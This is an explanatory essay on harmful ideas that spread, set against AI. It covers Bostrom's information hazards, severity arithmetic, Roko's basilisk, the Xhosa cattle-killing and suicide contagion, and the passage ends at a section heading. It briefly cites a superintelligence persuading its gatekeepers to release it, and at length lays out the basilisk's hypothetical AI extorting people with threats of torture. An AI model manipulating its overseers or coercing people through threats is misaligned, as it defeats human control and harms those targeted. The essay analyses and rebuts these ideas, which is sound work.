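# Memetic Hazards from AI: How Harmful Ideas Could Damage Societies, and Why Some Are Worse Than Others

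## What a memetic hazard is and how its severity is measured

A memetic hazard is an idea or piece of information, true or false, that harms people who take it in and, in the strict sense of the term, leads them to pass it on. The subject draws on evolutionary biology, which supplied the word "meme", and on a small philosophical literature about dangerous knowledge. It matters for AI because language models now write for and talk with very large numbers of people, and an AI could in principle invent harmful ideas, or spread existing ones, faster than any human author.

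Most examples are undramatic. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) describes a dying mother whose only son is fighting in a distant war. The son dies, and a letter with the news is on its way to her. If it arrives before she dies, she will spend her last days in despair instead of dying in peace. Reading the letter would hurt her badly, even though it is accurate and nobody means her any harm.

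The letter harms its reader but does not spread. A catchy tune can spread and do almost no harm. In *Memes and the Exploitation of Imagination*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1990) recalls catching himself humming "It Takes Two to Tango", a tune he thought dismal, and then passing it on to a lecture audience by telling them so. A memetic hazard in the strict sense both causes harm, as the letter does, and spreads, as the tune does.

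### Why harmful ideas can spread

In *Memes*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" for a unit of cultural transmission, such as a tune, a catch-phrase, a clothing fashion or a way of building arches. He argued that memes pass from brain to brain by imitation, much as genes pass from body to body, and that the ones people copy most come to dominate.

Dennett sets out three conditions that this must meet to count as evolution, none of which requires DNA or even life. There must be variation, meaning a steady supply of different versions. There must also be transmission, so that one version gives rise to others like it, and selection, which means that some versions leave more copies than others because of their features and their surroundings.

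Dawkins gives the example of Robert Burns's line "For auld lang syne", which nearly everyone now sings as "For the sake of auld lang syne". At some point a few singers added the extra words, and the mistake spread even though nobody preferred it and it didn't benefit the singers. It spread because children learn the song by ear at New Year, and the "s" and "k" of "sake" are easier to hear in a noisy room than anything in the correct line.

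Memetic hazards are possible because an idea can spread without doing its holders any good. Dennett thinks most ideas spread because people have reason to value them, but he lists exceptions. A chain letter warns of the terrible fates of those who broke the chain, and a conspiracy theory explains the lack of evidence for it by claiming that the conspirators are powerful enough to hide it. Dawkins adds the doctrine of hell fire, which has caused believers great anguish and, in his view, perpetuates itself through that same psychological force. If an idea's harm is only a side effect, a gentler version might spread just as well and replace the original, but not if the harm is what makes the idea stick.

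Dawkins grants that a meme that sent its holders over cliffs would tend to die out with them. But he thinks a meme can sometimes survive the deaths of its holders, because a well-publicised martyrdom can inspire others to die for the same cause.

Most scientists who study culture do not use meme theory in its original form. Mesoudi (2024), in *Cultural Evolution*, counts memetics among the mid-century efforts that never produced a meaningful research programme, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) describes critics' objections to it. One is that people usually rebuild ideas rather than copy them. Someone who eats a good sponge cake and then bakes a similar one has probably used a recipe they already knew rather than worked it out from the taste. Another is that ideas tend to have many sources, as when a person comes to believe in God after years among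 believers rather than through any one of them. A third is that ideas do not come in separate units, because a belief about God is connected to beliefs about forgiveness, love and much else. Dawkins himself wrote in 1989 that he was not sure human culture could support a real Darwinian process.

These are good objections to the claim that memes behave like genes, but they don't undermine the weaker claim that ideas vary, pass between people and differ in how readily people take them up. The concept of a memetic hazard requires only the weaker claim. Modern research helps explain the differences in uptake. Mesoudi reports that people tend to copy prestigious people, conform to the majority, and pick up emotionally striking information more readily than dull information. The sponge cake example is still a practical warning that similar beliefs can appear in many people because they share a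 background or consult the same source, so a large number of believers does not prove that any of them passed the belief on.

### Information that harms the person who has it

Bostrom's paper supplied most of the vocabulary for dangerous knowledge. He defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may "cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The second part of the definition covers the familiar cases, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon, where the information usually endangers people other than the person who has it. Memetic hazards resemble a different group of cases, in which the information harms the person who knows it. Bostrom lists these under several headings, and the table shows the main ones.

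| Type of hazard | How the knower comes to harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disappointment | Bad news causes distress | The letter to the dying mother |
| Spoiler | Early disclosure ruins fun that depends on suspense | Hearing the result of a match before watching it |
| Mindset | A body of knowledge changes someone's basic attitude for the worse | Nietzsche's "excess of history", which saps the zest for life |
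| Distraction and temptation | Information pulls attention or desire against better judgement | A vivid account of a great wine, read by a recovering alcoholic |
| Role model | Exposure to a bad example shapes conduct, even in people who know it is bad | Delinquent friends |
| Biasing | Information feeds an existing bias | A good quiz score, given to someone already conceited |
| Ideological | Information combines with a false belief and leads to bad action | A believer learns that scripture tells him to drink sea water |
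| Neuropsychological | Quirks of the brain turn an ordinary input into an injury | Flickering light that triggers epilepsy |
| Commitment | Knowledge weakens someone's position in a contest | A blackmailer's target, who was safe until she learned of the threat |
| Knowing too much | Other people turn on the knower | Those who knew how Stalin's wife really died |

The hazards in every row but the last two work through the knower's own mind. The last two are less like memetic hazards because the damage comes from what other people do.

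The wording of an idea can also affect how hazardous it is. Bostrom uses the term "evocation hazard" for cases where a vivid description triggers mental processes that a dry account of the same event would not. If he is right, two descriptions of the same fact can pose different hazards, and a writer who can try thousands of phrasings has more ways to cause harm than the facts alone would suggest. He also outlined an AI case, in which a superintelligence that can only exchange text with its human gatekeepers persuades people to do its bidding.

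The typology does not rank the hazards. A spoiled football match and a ruined life can both count as harms, and Bostrom explicitly declines to estimate how common or serious the various harms are.

### The dispute over names

In casual use, "infohazard", short for Bostrom's "information hazard", drifted towards the narrower meaning of information that hurts whoever knows it. To separate the two uses, a February 2020 post on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, proposed "memetic hazard" for the narrower one.

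The proposal drew an objection in the comments that memes include falsehoods, slogans and plans, and that "memetic" describes how something spreads, not whom it hurts. On that reading, a memetic hazard should be any harmful idea that spreads well, which is a wider class than information hazards because it includes falsehoods. The writer accepted this and switched to "cognitohazard", a term from the SCP Foundation, a collaborative fiction project. Another commenter then objected that people who used "memetic hazard" already meant knower-harming information by it, and that moving an established name to something else causes more confusion than keeping a poor one. The same commenter had also seen people use the term for a directly harmful idea that encourages its holders to spread it, but thought that sense was hard to define precisely.

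The argument over terminology continues. LessWrong's index page on the subject, *Information Hazards*, still limits the term to true information, as Bostrom did. It also lists a 2022 post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that argues against calling collectively destructive information an "infohazard", and several later posts that use another term, "exfohazard".

*Memetic downside risks* (Aird, 2020), written that same month for the research group Convergence Analysis, avoided the contested phrase. It defined a memetic downside risk as a risk of unintended harm from the way an idea changes as it spreads. The original idea may be sound. For example, 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, popularised "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate more. The charity always regarded this as one strategy among many, suitable for a minority. A simpler and more striking version,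 in which the charity just tells people to get rich and give the money away, spread more easily and put off people who might otherwise have been interested.

Aird suggests that ideas tend to drift towards simplicity, salience, usefulness, and the mere appearance of usefulness. For example, the claim that a treatment "cures cancer" spreads more easily than the claim that it showed promise in a small, unrepresentative sample. He concedes that much of this is speculative. Drift still matters for severity, because the version of an idea that reaches the millionth person may be much worse than the version its author released.

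The definition at the top of this section draws on both usages. In the wide sense, a memetic hazard harms the people who take it in. In the strict sense, it also leads them to pass it on. The 2020 commenter set the strict sense aside, but it is the only one in which the word "memetic" adds meaning. Precision is difficult but manageable, since researchers can at least try to measure how far holders pass an idea on.

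Falsehoods belong in the definition because the harm often does not depend on truth. A letter that wrongly reported the son's death would have hurt the mother just as much. Bostrom left out false information because many of its harms are obvious, not because they are small. His own sea-water case shows how hard it is to separate true information from false. The scripture does contain the command, but the believer is harmed only because he also holds a false belief about scripture. Some dangerous ideas, such as "break off contact with anyone who doubts", are neither true nor false. Truth matters more for the remedy, because debunking is an option only when an idea is false, and even then it only sometimes works.

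### A scale of severity

Five factors separate a mild hazard from a severe one.

| Factor | Mild end | Severe end |
|---|---|---|
| Share of exposed people harmed | A rare few | Most of those who meet the idea |
| Depth of harm | A spoiled evening | Psychosis, ruin or death |
| Duration and reversibility | Gone by morning | Permanent |
| Breadth of the susceptible population | A small group with unusual beliefs | Almost anyone |
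| Reproduction number | Near zero | Well above 1 |

An idea's share is the fraction of people harmed among those who have encountered it, while its breadth is the number of people in the world whom it could harm if it reached them. Roko's basilisk, an argument said to harm whoever understands it, might in principle trouble a large share of a very small audience. An idea can also have great depth but little spread. Some chatbot users have developed severe delusions over long conversations, but each delusion may stay with one person.

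The effects of a harmful idea may be hard to reverse. Aird's essay cites research in which information that people first believed kept influencing their reasoning after a retraction, even when they remembered the retraction well.

In 1997, an episode of a Japanese cartoon showed an explosion with a strobe effect. Bostrom reports mild symptoms in 5 to 10% of viewers, and ambulances took 685 children to hospital, though there were no reports of long-term damage. The episode affected a high share of a broad population, but the harm was mostly mild and brief. Its reproduction number was about zero, because describing a strobe light to someone doesn't pass on its effect. Bostrom adds that some of the mild cases may have been epidemic hysteria. If so, fear of the cartoon was also spreading, and that fear was a properly memetic hazard.

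Two formulas tie the factors together. The first gives the total damage:

*Expected harm = people exposed × share harmed × harm per person*

Depth and duration together make up the harm per person. The second formula comes from the study of epidemics and describes the spread:

*Reproduction number = contacts per adopter × chance that a contact adopts*

An adopter is someone who takes up the idea, and contacts are the new people that adopter passes it to. If adopters average more than one contact each, each round of adopters is larger than the last, and if they average fewer than one, the idea dies out.

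Two invented examples show how harm can be counted in lost days of ordinary life. A false scare about tap water reaches a billion people, and one in twenty loses a day to worry. The harm is 1,000,000,000 × 0.05 × 1, or 50 million days. A creed reaches ten thousand people, and one in ten adopts it, abandons job and family, and needs 1,000 days to recover. The harm is 10,000 × 0.1 × 1,000, or 1 million days. The creed is 2,000 times worse for each person exposed to it (an expected loss of 100 days, compared with 0.05 days), but the scare does 50 times more harm in total.

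That holds only if the creed does not spread. Suppose each adopter talks to twelve new people and one in ten of them adopts. The reproduction number is then 12 × 0.1 = 1.2. The first thousand adopters expose 12,000 people, of whom 1,200 adopt and expose another 14,400, and each wave is a fifth larger than the one before.

| Wave | Newly exposed | Exposed so far | Days lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
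| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 5 | 20,700 | 74,400 | 7 million |
| 10 | 51,600 | 260,000 | 26 million |
| 14 | 107,000 | 592,000 | 59 million |
| 30 | 1.98 million | 11.8 million | 1,180 million |

The creed overtakes the scare in the fourteenth wave, after about three months if each wave takes a week. If each adopter had talked to eight people instead of twelve, the reproduction number would have been 0.8, and the creed would have died out after exposing about 50,000 people, with a total loss of 5 million days. A modest difference in how many people each adopter tells can therefore matter more than a large difference in how badly the idea hurts each person.

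Breadth limits how many people can adopt an idea. If one person in ten is susceptible, an isolated country of a million people contains 100,000 possible adopters. In the simplest epidemic model, a creed whose adopters each convert 1.2 others at first stops spreading after roughly a third of those 100,000 have adopted it, because adopters increasingly talk to people who already believe. That comes to about 35 million lost days, still fewer than the scare caused. In a population of 100 million, the same creed would cause around 3 billion lost days.

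In this arithmetic, a thousand people who each lose a day count the same as one person who loses a thousand days. Many moral philosophers would reject that, which is a reason to report depth separately as well as in the total. The reproduction number also varies as the idea changes and as people learn to resist it. Deep harm may itself lower the number, since someone who has broken with family and colleagues has fewer people to tell. The number counts only what adopters pass on, so a broadcaster, or a chatbot that talks to millions of users directly, can expose many people to an idea whose reproduction number is zero.

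### Harm to what people share

The first formula adds up injuries to individuals, so it leaves out damage to things that people hold in common. Bostrom's category of "norm hazard" covers part of this damage. It refers to information that upsets the shared expectations on which a social norm depends. His broadest example is money. A banknote works because each person expects others to accept it, and anything that destroys that expectation destroys the currency. Similarly, people do well by following the rules where corruption is rare, but honesty puts them at a disadvantage where everyone expects cheating. An idea that persuades enough people that everyone else cheats can move a society from the better state to the worse one. This harms even people who never heard the idea, and who are therefore not included in the count of people exposed.

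This can happen even when everyone reasons well. Bostrom imagines hundreds of fans driving to a music festival who reach a junction where vandals have wrecked the signs. Each driver's hunch has a two-in-three chance of being right. If the first two cars turn the same way, every later driver sensibly trusts two hunches over one and follows. There is a one-in-nine chance that the first two are both wrong, in which case everybody gets lost and the organisers cancel the festival. If thick fog had hidden the other cars, about two thirds of the fans would have arrived, and the rest could have followed the sound of the music. Seeing the other cars made each driver's choice more reasonable but exposed the group to total failure.

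Some ideas may even benefit the people who hold them while harming society. Aird points to evidence that people adopt political beliefs partly to show loyalty to their group. A more extreme belief can show that loyalty more clearly, so the holder gains standing while society gets bad policy and deeper division. If severity were measured only by harm to adopters, such an idea would look harmless or even beneficial.

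Shared harm therefore needs its own entry on the scale, based on how many people rely on what was damaged, how much weaker it has become, and how long it would take to rebuild. Shared harm also tends to arrive suddenly. A currency can withstand much doubt and then fail within days, so the first formula, in which damage is proportional to the number of believers, does not fit. Shared harm makes other hazards worse too, because people who no longer trust doctors, courts or newspapers are harder to reach with a correction and to organise for a common response.

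## Roko's basilisk: an argument said to harm whoever understands it

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument about AI that is probably the most famous candidate for a memetic hazard. According to the argument, a future AI might torture people who knew it could exist and did not help create it. On this reasoning, only people who have heard the argument are at risk, so explaining it to someone would harm them.

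The argument almost certainly fails, but it has distressed some readers. The reasons it fails also help explain why so few people find it frightening.

### How the argument runs

Roko started from a puzzle in decision theory, the study of rational choice. *Roko's basilisk*, a reference article on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, explains it with a prisoner's dilemma played for money. If both players cooperate, each gets $10, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so causal decision theory, the standard theory, recommends it. But if the players are exact copies of each other, they will make the same choice, so they will get either $10 each or $1 each, and cooperating is better.

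Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, had proposed "timeless decision theory" to get that better result. An agent that follows it considers how its own choice matches another agent's, even when neither choice causes the other. Two such agents could in principle cooperate without ever meeting, even if they lived centuries apart. LessWrong users call this "acausal trade".

Roko saw that threats might work in the same way. In the Alignment Forum version, Alice lives now and Bob will exist later. Alice knows Bob's program exactly and can see that he will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she doesn't. If she is certain that Bob will exist, she has a reason to pay him. But if Bob's program followed causal decision theory, she could see that he would never spend resources punishing a choice already made, and she would keep her money.

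With a superintelligent AI in Bob's place, the argument has six steps:

1. Humanity builds a superintelligent AI that acts on humanity's own considered values.
2. People die every day that the AI does not exist, so it would prefer to have existed sooner.
3. People who foresee the AI can bring it about sooner, for instance by donating to research.
4. They will do more if they expect punishment for doing too little.
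5. The AI therefore has a reason to punish those who did too little, and if they are long dead it can punish simulations of them.
6. The threat can only influence people who have thought of it, so those are the people the AI would punish.

Roko's post was about donors who knew of the risks to human survival but gave less than all their disposable income. He called the punishment unjust, but "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". He meant this as an objection to Yudkowsky's plan for giving an AI humanity's values, and concluded that nobody should build such an AI. Many later retellings reversed his point and presented the argument as a demand to help the AI, an example of the drift Aird describes.

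### What the argument needs

The article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, lists about a dozen assumptions behind the argument. The argument depends mainly on three of them. First, the AI and the person must each be able to predict the other, so the AI has to reconstruct someone who may have died long ago, and the person has to know how an unbuilt superintelligence would reason. Second, the two must be able to bargain without ever exchanging a message. Third, the AI must actually carry out its threat once it exists. The victim also has to care what happens to a simulation, which usually means believing that an exact copy of a person is that person.

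The last step of the bargain is the easiest to dispute. By the time the AI exists, people have already helped or failed to help, and torturing them uses resources without changing that. An AI that follows causal decision theory would therefore have no reason to do it. The objection is weaker under timeless decision theory, because an AI that follows that theory might stick to a wasteful policy for the sake of its effect on people who foresaw it.

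Yudkowsky's 2014 reply, which the Alignment Forum quotes at length, also addresses that possibility. The AI benefits when people believe its threat, whether or not it later tortures anyone. Suppose that existing sooner is worth 1,000 units to the AI, that belief in the threat makes this one percentage point more likely, and that carrying out the torture uses up 1 unit. The belief is then worth 10 units, and an AI that carries out the threat ends up with 9, one fewer than an AI that bluffs. Carrying it out could benefit the AI only if people in the present could tell the two kinds of AI apart. Alice could do that because she had Bob's program, but nobody has the program of a superintelligence that does not exist. Yudkowsky thought nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become a victim of this blackmail even by trying.

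*Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a LessWrong post from April 2026 that readers voted down to a score of −8, disputes this. It argues that a person needs to understand only the short reasoning that leads to the threat, not the AI's whole mind, and that the AI could save resources by torturing people in only a few randomly chosen worlds. But using fewer resources does not give the AI a reason to torture anyone. The AI could also go through the same reasoning and then discard it. The post accepts that anyone who trusted the reasoning would then have been mistaken, and it offers no way for that person to find out.

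A person can also remove the incentive by refusing to respond to such threats. In the example above, the one-percentage-point gain falls to zero, so an AI that punishes loses 1 unit and gains nothing. In his first reply to Roko, Yudkowsky recommended accepting trades that benefit both sides and ignoring blackmail.

He later described a similar policy for a game in which two players must agree on how to divide $10 or else get nothing. Suppose one player considers $5 each fair, and the other demands $6. The first player agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, and would have done better by asking for $5.

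This defence has a gap because, according to the Alignment Forum article, nobody has worked out a complete theory of when agents like these can resist blackmail. The 2026 post also argues that the policy may come too late for someone who has already thought about the basilisk at length. That objection is weaker, because an AI would gain only from what a person does, not from how long they worried. An AI that can simulate someone well enough to threaten them can also predict that they will refuse, no matter when they decided to.

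The argument also singles out one AI from a vast number of possible ones. Another AI might punish everyone who helped the first. Critics have long made a similar objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward and punishment are so large. They object that some other god might punish people who believe for that reason. According to RationalWiki, Roko accepted in 2020 that this objection applies to the basilisk.

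The 2026 post replies that the opposite threats need not cancel exactly. It argues that an AI built on this planet within decades is a more definite prospect than an arbitrary god, and that even a 0.1% chance of extreme torture would matter enormously. But a frightened reader could give the same 0.1% to an AI that punishes helpers. Nobody has evidence about which demand is more likely, and the reader would need that evidence to justify acting on the threat.

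The post's one good observation is that LessWrong users mostly agree that the argument fails but disagree about why. This disagreement weakens the case against the argument less than it seems to, because the objections are compatible and one sound objection is enough to defeat it. But it does leave anxious readers without a single refutation that everyone accepts.

### The ban and the people it upset

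Roko wrote in his post that someone at the Singularity Institute, the AI research organisation Yudkowsky had co-founded, had worried about this kind of punishment so much that they had terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky replied furiously, partly in capital letters, called Roko an idiot, and within four hours had deleted the post and the discussion under it. In a notice that RationalWiki reproduces, he wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He then banned the subject, and the ban lasted until October 2015.

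Many outsiders concluded that Yudkowsky believed the argument. He later said he had never thought Roko's scenario was right, but had feared that somebody might find a variant that worked. He believed that thinking about such variants could not benefit anyone, so he saw no reason to expose people to them. He admitted that shouting at Roko had been foolish, and RationalWiki reports that he called the deletion "a huge mistake".

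The ban made the idea famous. RationalWiki covered it while LessWrong users could not discuss it openly, and in 2014 the magazine *Slate* ran an article headlined "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". The webcomic *xkcd* and the television comedy *Silicon Valley* later referred to it. In his paper on information hazards, published the year after the ban began, Bostrom advised that the best response is often to carry on as though no hazard existed.

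Censorship also made the idea worse for people it had already frightened, because it removed many counterarguments, which were the material most likely to reassure them. RationalWiki's editors say they began receiving emails from distressed LessWrong readers and wrote their article partly in response.

The evidence on how many people suffered is thin. A 2016 survey of LessWrong readers and former readers, whose results RationalWiki reproduces, asked whether they had ever felt "any sort of anxiety" about the basilisk:

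| Response | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Had felt anxious about it | 8.8% | 142 |
| Had felt anxious, but put it down to being a general worrier | 11.8% | 189 |
| Had never felt anxious about it | 79.4% | 1,275 |

About a fifth of respondents had felt some anxiety, but the question did not distinguish brief unease from months of dread. The respondents had also chosen to take part and came from the community most likely to accept the argument's premises.

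A better sign of serious distress comes from *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (Raemon, 2023). Raemon, who helps run LessWrong, reports that about once a month a new user turns up worried about the basilisk or something similar. That doesn't count people who worry but never post. One commenter on the article had been thinking about the subject for about ten months and felt stuck.

Explanations rarely help these users, who reply with edge cases the explanations did not cover. Raemon suspects that the search for certainty keeps the anxiety going. The article recommends sleep, exercise, friends and, if needed, a therapist. Raemon guesses that more than 30% of people who stay anxious for over a month have symptoms of depression or anxiety that warrant medical attention. Some of them may already have been anxious and focused that anxiety on the basilisk, in which case the argument did not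 cause all of their distress.

The most troubling case involves Ziz LaSota, the central figure in a small group known as the Zizians, whom *The New York Times* described in 2025 as preoccupied with the basilisk. Authorities have linked members of the group to several killings. LaSota's blog described a growing belief that continuing to try to save the world would lead to torture by a coalition of unfriendly AIs. This is close to the opposite of Roko's threat, in which the AI punishes people for doing too little. Nobody has shown that the basilisk led to the violence, and the group had many other unusual beliefs.

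On the report's scale of severity, the basilisk can do deep harm, but only to very few people. To be susceptible, people have to expect a superintelligence, take acausal bargaining seriously and, in most versions, regard a simulation of them as themselves. Even these beliefs are usually not enough. Raemon knows roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously and don't worry about extortion. A tendency towards anxiety probably matters as much as the philosophical beliefs.

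The basilisk is also a poor example of a memetic hazard in the strict sense. A person who believes the argument has a reason to keep quiet about it, because telling friends would endanger them. Most people who spread it did not believe it and were curious, amused or critical of LessWrong.

### A hazard that would work on almost anyone

A hazard that did not depend on its victim's beliefs could be far more severe. David Langford imagined one in "BLIT", a 1988 science fiction short story in which a man called Robbo paints an image on a wall as an act of terrorism. The image forces the brain into thoughts it cannot handle, and people who see it die. The story gave this kind of hazard the name "basilisk", after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

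Langford's image would rank at the severe end for share, depth, duration and breadth, since it kills almost anyone who sees it, whatever they believe. Its reproduction number would still be about zero, because its victims die and cannot show it to anyone else. To reach new victims, it would need people like Robbo, or a machine with access to millions of screens, to keep displaying it.

Nobody has found an image like this. The closest real event is the strobe effect in a 1997 episode of the Japanese cartoon *Pokémon*. As many as 12,000 children reportedly had symptoms. In *Pokémon contagion* (2001), Benjamin Radford and Robert Bartholomew noted that doctors diagnosed photosensitive epilepsy, in which flashing light triggers seizures, in only a tiny fraction of those affected. They attributed most of the other cases to anxiety set off by dramatic news reports about a small number of genuine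 seizures.

The flashes could therefore cause a seizure in a susceptible viewer, but most children who watched the episode were unharmed. Only the fear could spread, and if Radford and Bartholomew are right, news reports spread it to far more children than had seizures.

A second piece of evidence comes from adversarial images, which are pictures that researchers have changed slightly, often too slightly to notice, so that an image-recognition system mistakes them for something else. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (*Nature Communications*, 2023), Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether such changes affect people too. They showed participants pairs of altered pictures and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, when neither showed one.

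Participants chose the picture altered towards "cat" slightly but reliably more than half the time, the rate expected if the changes had no effect on people. The effect appeared even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

So people can be sensitive to changes they do not consciously notice, and a machine can help find those changes. But the measured effect was a small bias in a forced choice between two pictures, which is very far from injury or death. Someone who describes the image to a friend also does not pass on the effect, because it depends on exact pixel values that the viewer never noticed.

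## The Xhosa cattle-killing and suicide contagion: severe harm without AI

Some ideas have done far more damage without AI than Roko's basilisk, which frightened a few people, or Langford's deadly image, which exists only in fiction. In 1856 and 1857, a prophecy led most of the Xhosa people of southern Africa to destroy their own food supply, and about 40,000 of them starved. Suicide contagion, the rise in suicides that often follows news of a celebrity's suicide, does much less harm each time but happens repeatedly.

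### What the prophecy told people to do

In *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, the historian Jeff Peires (1987) takes the story of the vision from the Xhosa writer William Gqoba, who published it in 1888. In 1856, two girls, one of them a teenager named Nongqawuse, were guarding fields from birds when two strangers approached. The strangers identified themselves as men who had died long before, and said that the whole nation would rise from the dead if people killed all their cattle. They said witchcraft had tainted the herds, so the old animals had to die before pure ones could come.

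Believers also had to destroy their stores of corn, stop planting and give up witchcraft. They dug new corn pits and built cattle-folds for the corn and cattle they expected. They also believed that the new cattle would be healthy, their dead would return, and blindness, disability and old age would end. The order to stop planting made the prophecy far more dangerous, because people who had killed their cattle might otherwise have lived on the next harvest.

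Peires estimates that the Xhosa killed 400,000 cattle in thirteen months, that 40,000 people starved, and that at least another 40,000 left home to look for food. He also writes that about 85% of Xhosa men took part, but he based that figure on how many had left home by December 1857 in seven badly affected chiefdoms, so the share for the whole nation may be lower. The cattle estimate relies on a colonial official's letter from January 1857, four months before the killing ended. South African History Online's *cattle killing movement* warns that most of the surviving sources come from colonial archives. The prophecy led to a catastrophe even if these numbers are quite inaccurate.

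### Why people believed it

Xhosa cattle were already dying of lungsickness when the killing began. This bacterial disease reached the Cape in 1853 on a ship carrying Friesian bulls, and it killed about 100,000 Xhosa cattle. Chief Phatho lost 2,400 of his 2,500. The Xhosa fenced off their herds and burned the surrounding pasture, but infected animals could look healthy for months. People could not eat the meat of a sick animal, and they could not legally sell the hide of one that had died of the disease. So an owner who expected to lose his herd anyway gave up less by killing it early.

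The Xhosa generally explained disasters on this scale by witchcraft or by their own wrongdoing. King Sarhili had more than twenty people executed for witchcraft or for breaking quarantine, but the disease kept spreading. Nongqawuse offered an explanation that fitted what people already believed, and something they could do about the disaster.

Britain had also taken large areas of Xhosa land over several decades, and in the war of 1850–53 its troops burned crops and seized cattle. George Grey, who arrived as governor in 1854, began placing British magistrates over the chiefs. Rumours then spread that Russia was defeating Britain in the Crimean War, and several prophets announced that the Russians were dead Xhosa warriors on their way to help.

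Little in the prophecy was entirely new. Nxele, a prophet active from 1816 to 1819, had told people to kill their red cattle and destroy their corn, and had promised that the dead would rise. Missionaries had been teaching the resurrection for decades. Peires concludes that the beliefs were rational given what the Xhosa knew, and that this is probably why they were so deadly.

*'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1986) compares chiefdoms, which gives a rough test of how much the disease mattered. Lungsickness never reached Chief Anta's herds, and his was the only Xhosa chiefdom that refused entirely to kill its cattle. Chief Feni opposed the killing for almost a year but began to slaughter his own cattle when they fell sick in April 1857, although the prophecy had already failed several times. The Mfengu, allies of the Cape Colony, also suffered very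 heavy losses to the disease, but almost all of them refused to kill. Peires therefore calls the disease a necessary but not sufficient cause.

### How the belief spread

Most Xhosa never met Nongqawuse and relied on rumour. Those who visited her saw black shapes in the water, and she and her uncle Mhlakaza told them these were the dead waiting to rise. Some visitors left convinced that she was a fraud, but Sarhili believed her and put his great moral authority behind her orders.

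Chiefs and other men who resisted also faced pressure from their followers and families. Chiefs who opposed the killing lost most of their followers to relatives who supported it. Families threatened reluctant men with spears, and wives went back to their parents when their husbands insisted on planting. The harmful behaviour could spread even to people who rejected the idea behind it. Gxabagxaba, one of Sarhili's councillors, said that he did not believe the prophets, but he finally killed his cattle out of obedience. He went insane and died soon afterwards.

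Nongqawuse first promised the resurrection for mid-August 1856. When it did not come, she and Mhlakaza blamed the people who still had cattle, saying the new herds could not rise until all the old ones were dead. Much like the conspiracy theories Dennett describes, this excuse explained away the evidence against the prophecy. Further dates passed in November, January, February and May, and the excuse made each failure a reason to put more pressure on unbelievers. The two sides came close to civil war. Ashforth (1991) notes in *The Xhosa Cattle Killing and the Politics of Memory* that most Xhosa destroyed their livelihood despite the early disappointments.

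Perhaps 15% of the Xhosa held out. The Xhosa called them "hard" and believers "soft". Women mostly supported the movement, but age, religion and attitudes to the British do not clearly distinguish believers from unbelievers. Peires thinks the clearest difference was in attitudes to sharing. Believers tended to keep to an older ethic of mutual aid, while many leading unbelievers were rich men who sold meat and corn that they were customarily expected to give away. If he is right, believers were vulnerable to the movement partly because they were willing to make sacrifices for their community.

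### What historians dispute

Colonial officials claimed that the chiefs had planned the cattle-killing to start a war. Peires rejects this in *The Late Great Plot* (1985), although he admits that a great many documents appear to support it. In 1987 he wrote that most Xhosa instead blamed Grey for tricking their ancestors, an explanation he does not accept either. If Grey had tricked them, the cattle-killing would be a case of a government using a harmful idea as a weapon.

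Peires's account has critics. Sirayi (1991), in *The African perspective of the 1856/1857 cattle-killing movement*, objects that nearly all the theories in what he calls the "White perspective", including the one about lungsickness, place the root cause with the Xhosa themselves. He argues that African creative writers take a contrary view. The historian Helen Bradford argues that scholars have paid too little attention to Nongqawuse and to the prophecies' criticism of Xhosa society at the time. Peires disputes what he considers her feminist reading, according to the University of Cape Town's *Jeff Peires Reprises 'The Dead Will Arise' for History in Public Life* (2022).

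Scholars also disagree about who Mhlakaza was. Peires identified him as Wilhelm Goliath, a Christian convert who had worked for an archdeacon, which would help explain the Christian elements in the prophecy. Davies (2007) calls that identification a "delusion" in the subtitle of *Raising the dead*. If Peires was wrong, the Christian ideas could still have come from the missions or from Nxele.

Sirayi's objection matters most for judging how dangerous the prophecy was. Conquest had left the Xhosa poor and desperate, and the same prophecy had almost no effect on the Mfengu. The prophecy did enormous harm by leading people to destroy food they would otherwise have kept, but it probably would not have done so in a secure and prosperous society.

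### Suicide contagion

Researchers call the rise in suicides following media coverage of a suicide the Werther effect, named for the hero of a 1774 Goethe novel whose suicide reportedly inspired imitators. The best summary of the evidence is *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, a 2020 meta-analysis in the medical journal *BMJ* by Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues. It reviewed 31 studies and pooled 14 of them to estimate the effect of reports of celebrity suicides. Suicides rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%) in the period after the reports, typically 28 days.

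Suppose a country of 100 million people normally has 1,000 suicides in four weeks. A 13% rise would mean 130 more deaths, or about one for every 770,000 people. That would be a terrible loss, even though almost everyone who saw the news would be physically unharmed.

Suicides rose by 17% after the deaths of entertainers and by 8% after those of other celebrities. For suicide coverage in general, each additional article was associated with a rise of only 0.2%, and the confidence interval included zero. That average may hide differences between stories that could encourage suicide and stories that could prevent it, because it combines both.

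The 13% figure is uncertain. Results varied widely between studies, and three of the 14 covered the same actor's death. Keeping only one of those three lowered the estimate to 10%. There were also signs that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished, which would mean the true effect is smaller. But some studies included politicians few people knew, which probably lowered the average.

The studies compared deaths before and after coverage, so they cannot prove that coverage caused the rise. However, when reports described how a celebrity had died, suicides by the same method rose by 30%, which is hard to explain by a general increase in distress. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (Domaradzki, 2021) reviewed 108 papers and concluded that most of the research points to a causal link.

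### Stories that protect and rules for reporters

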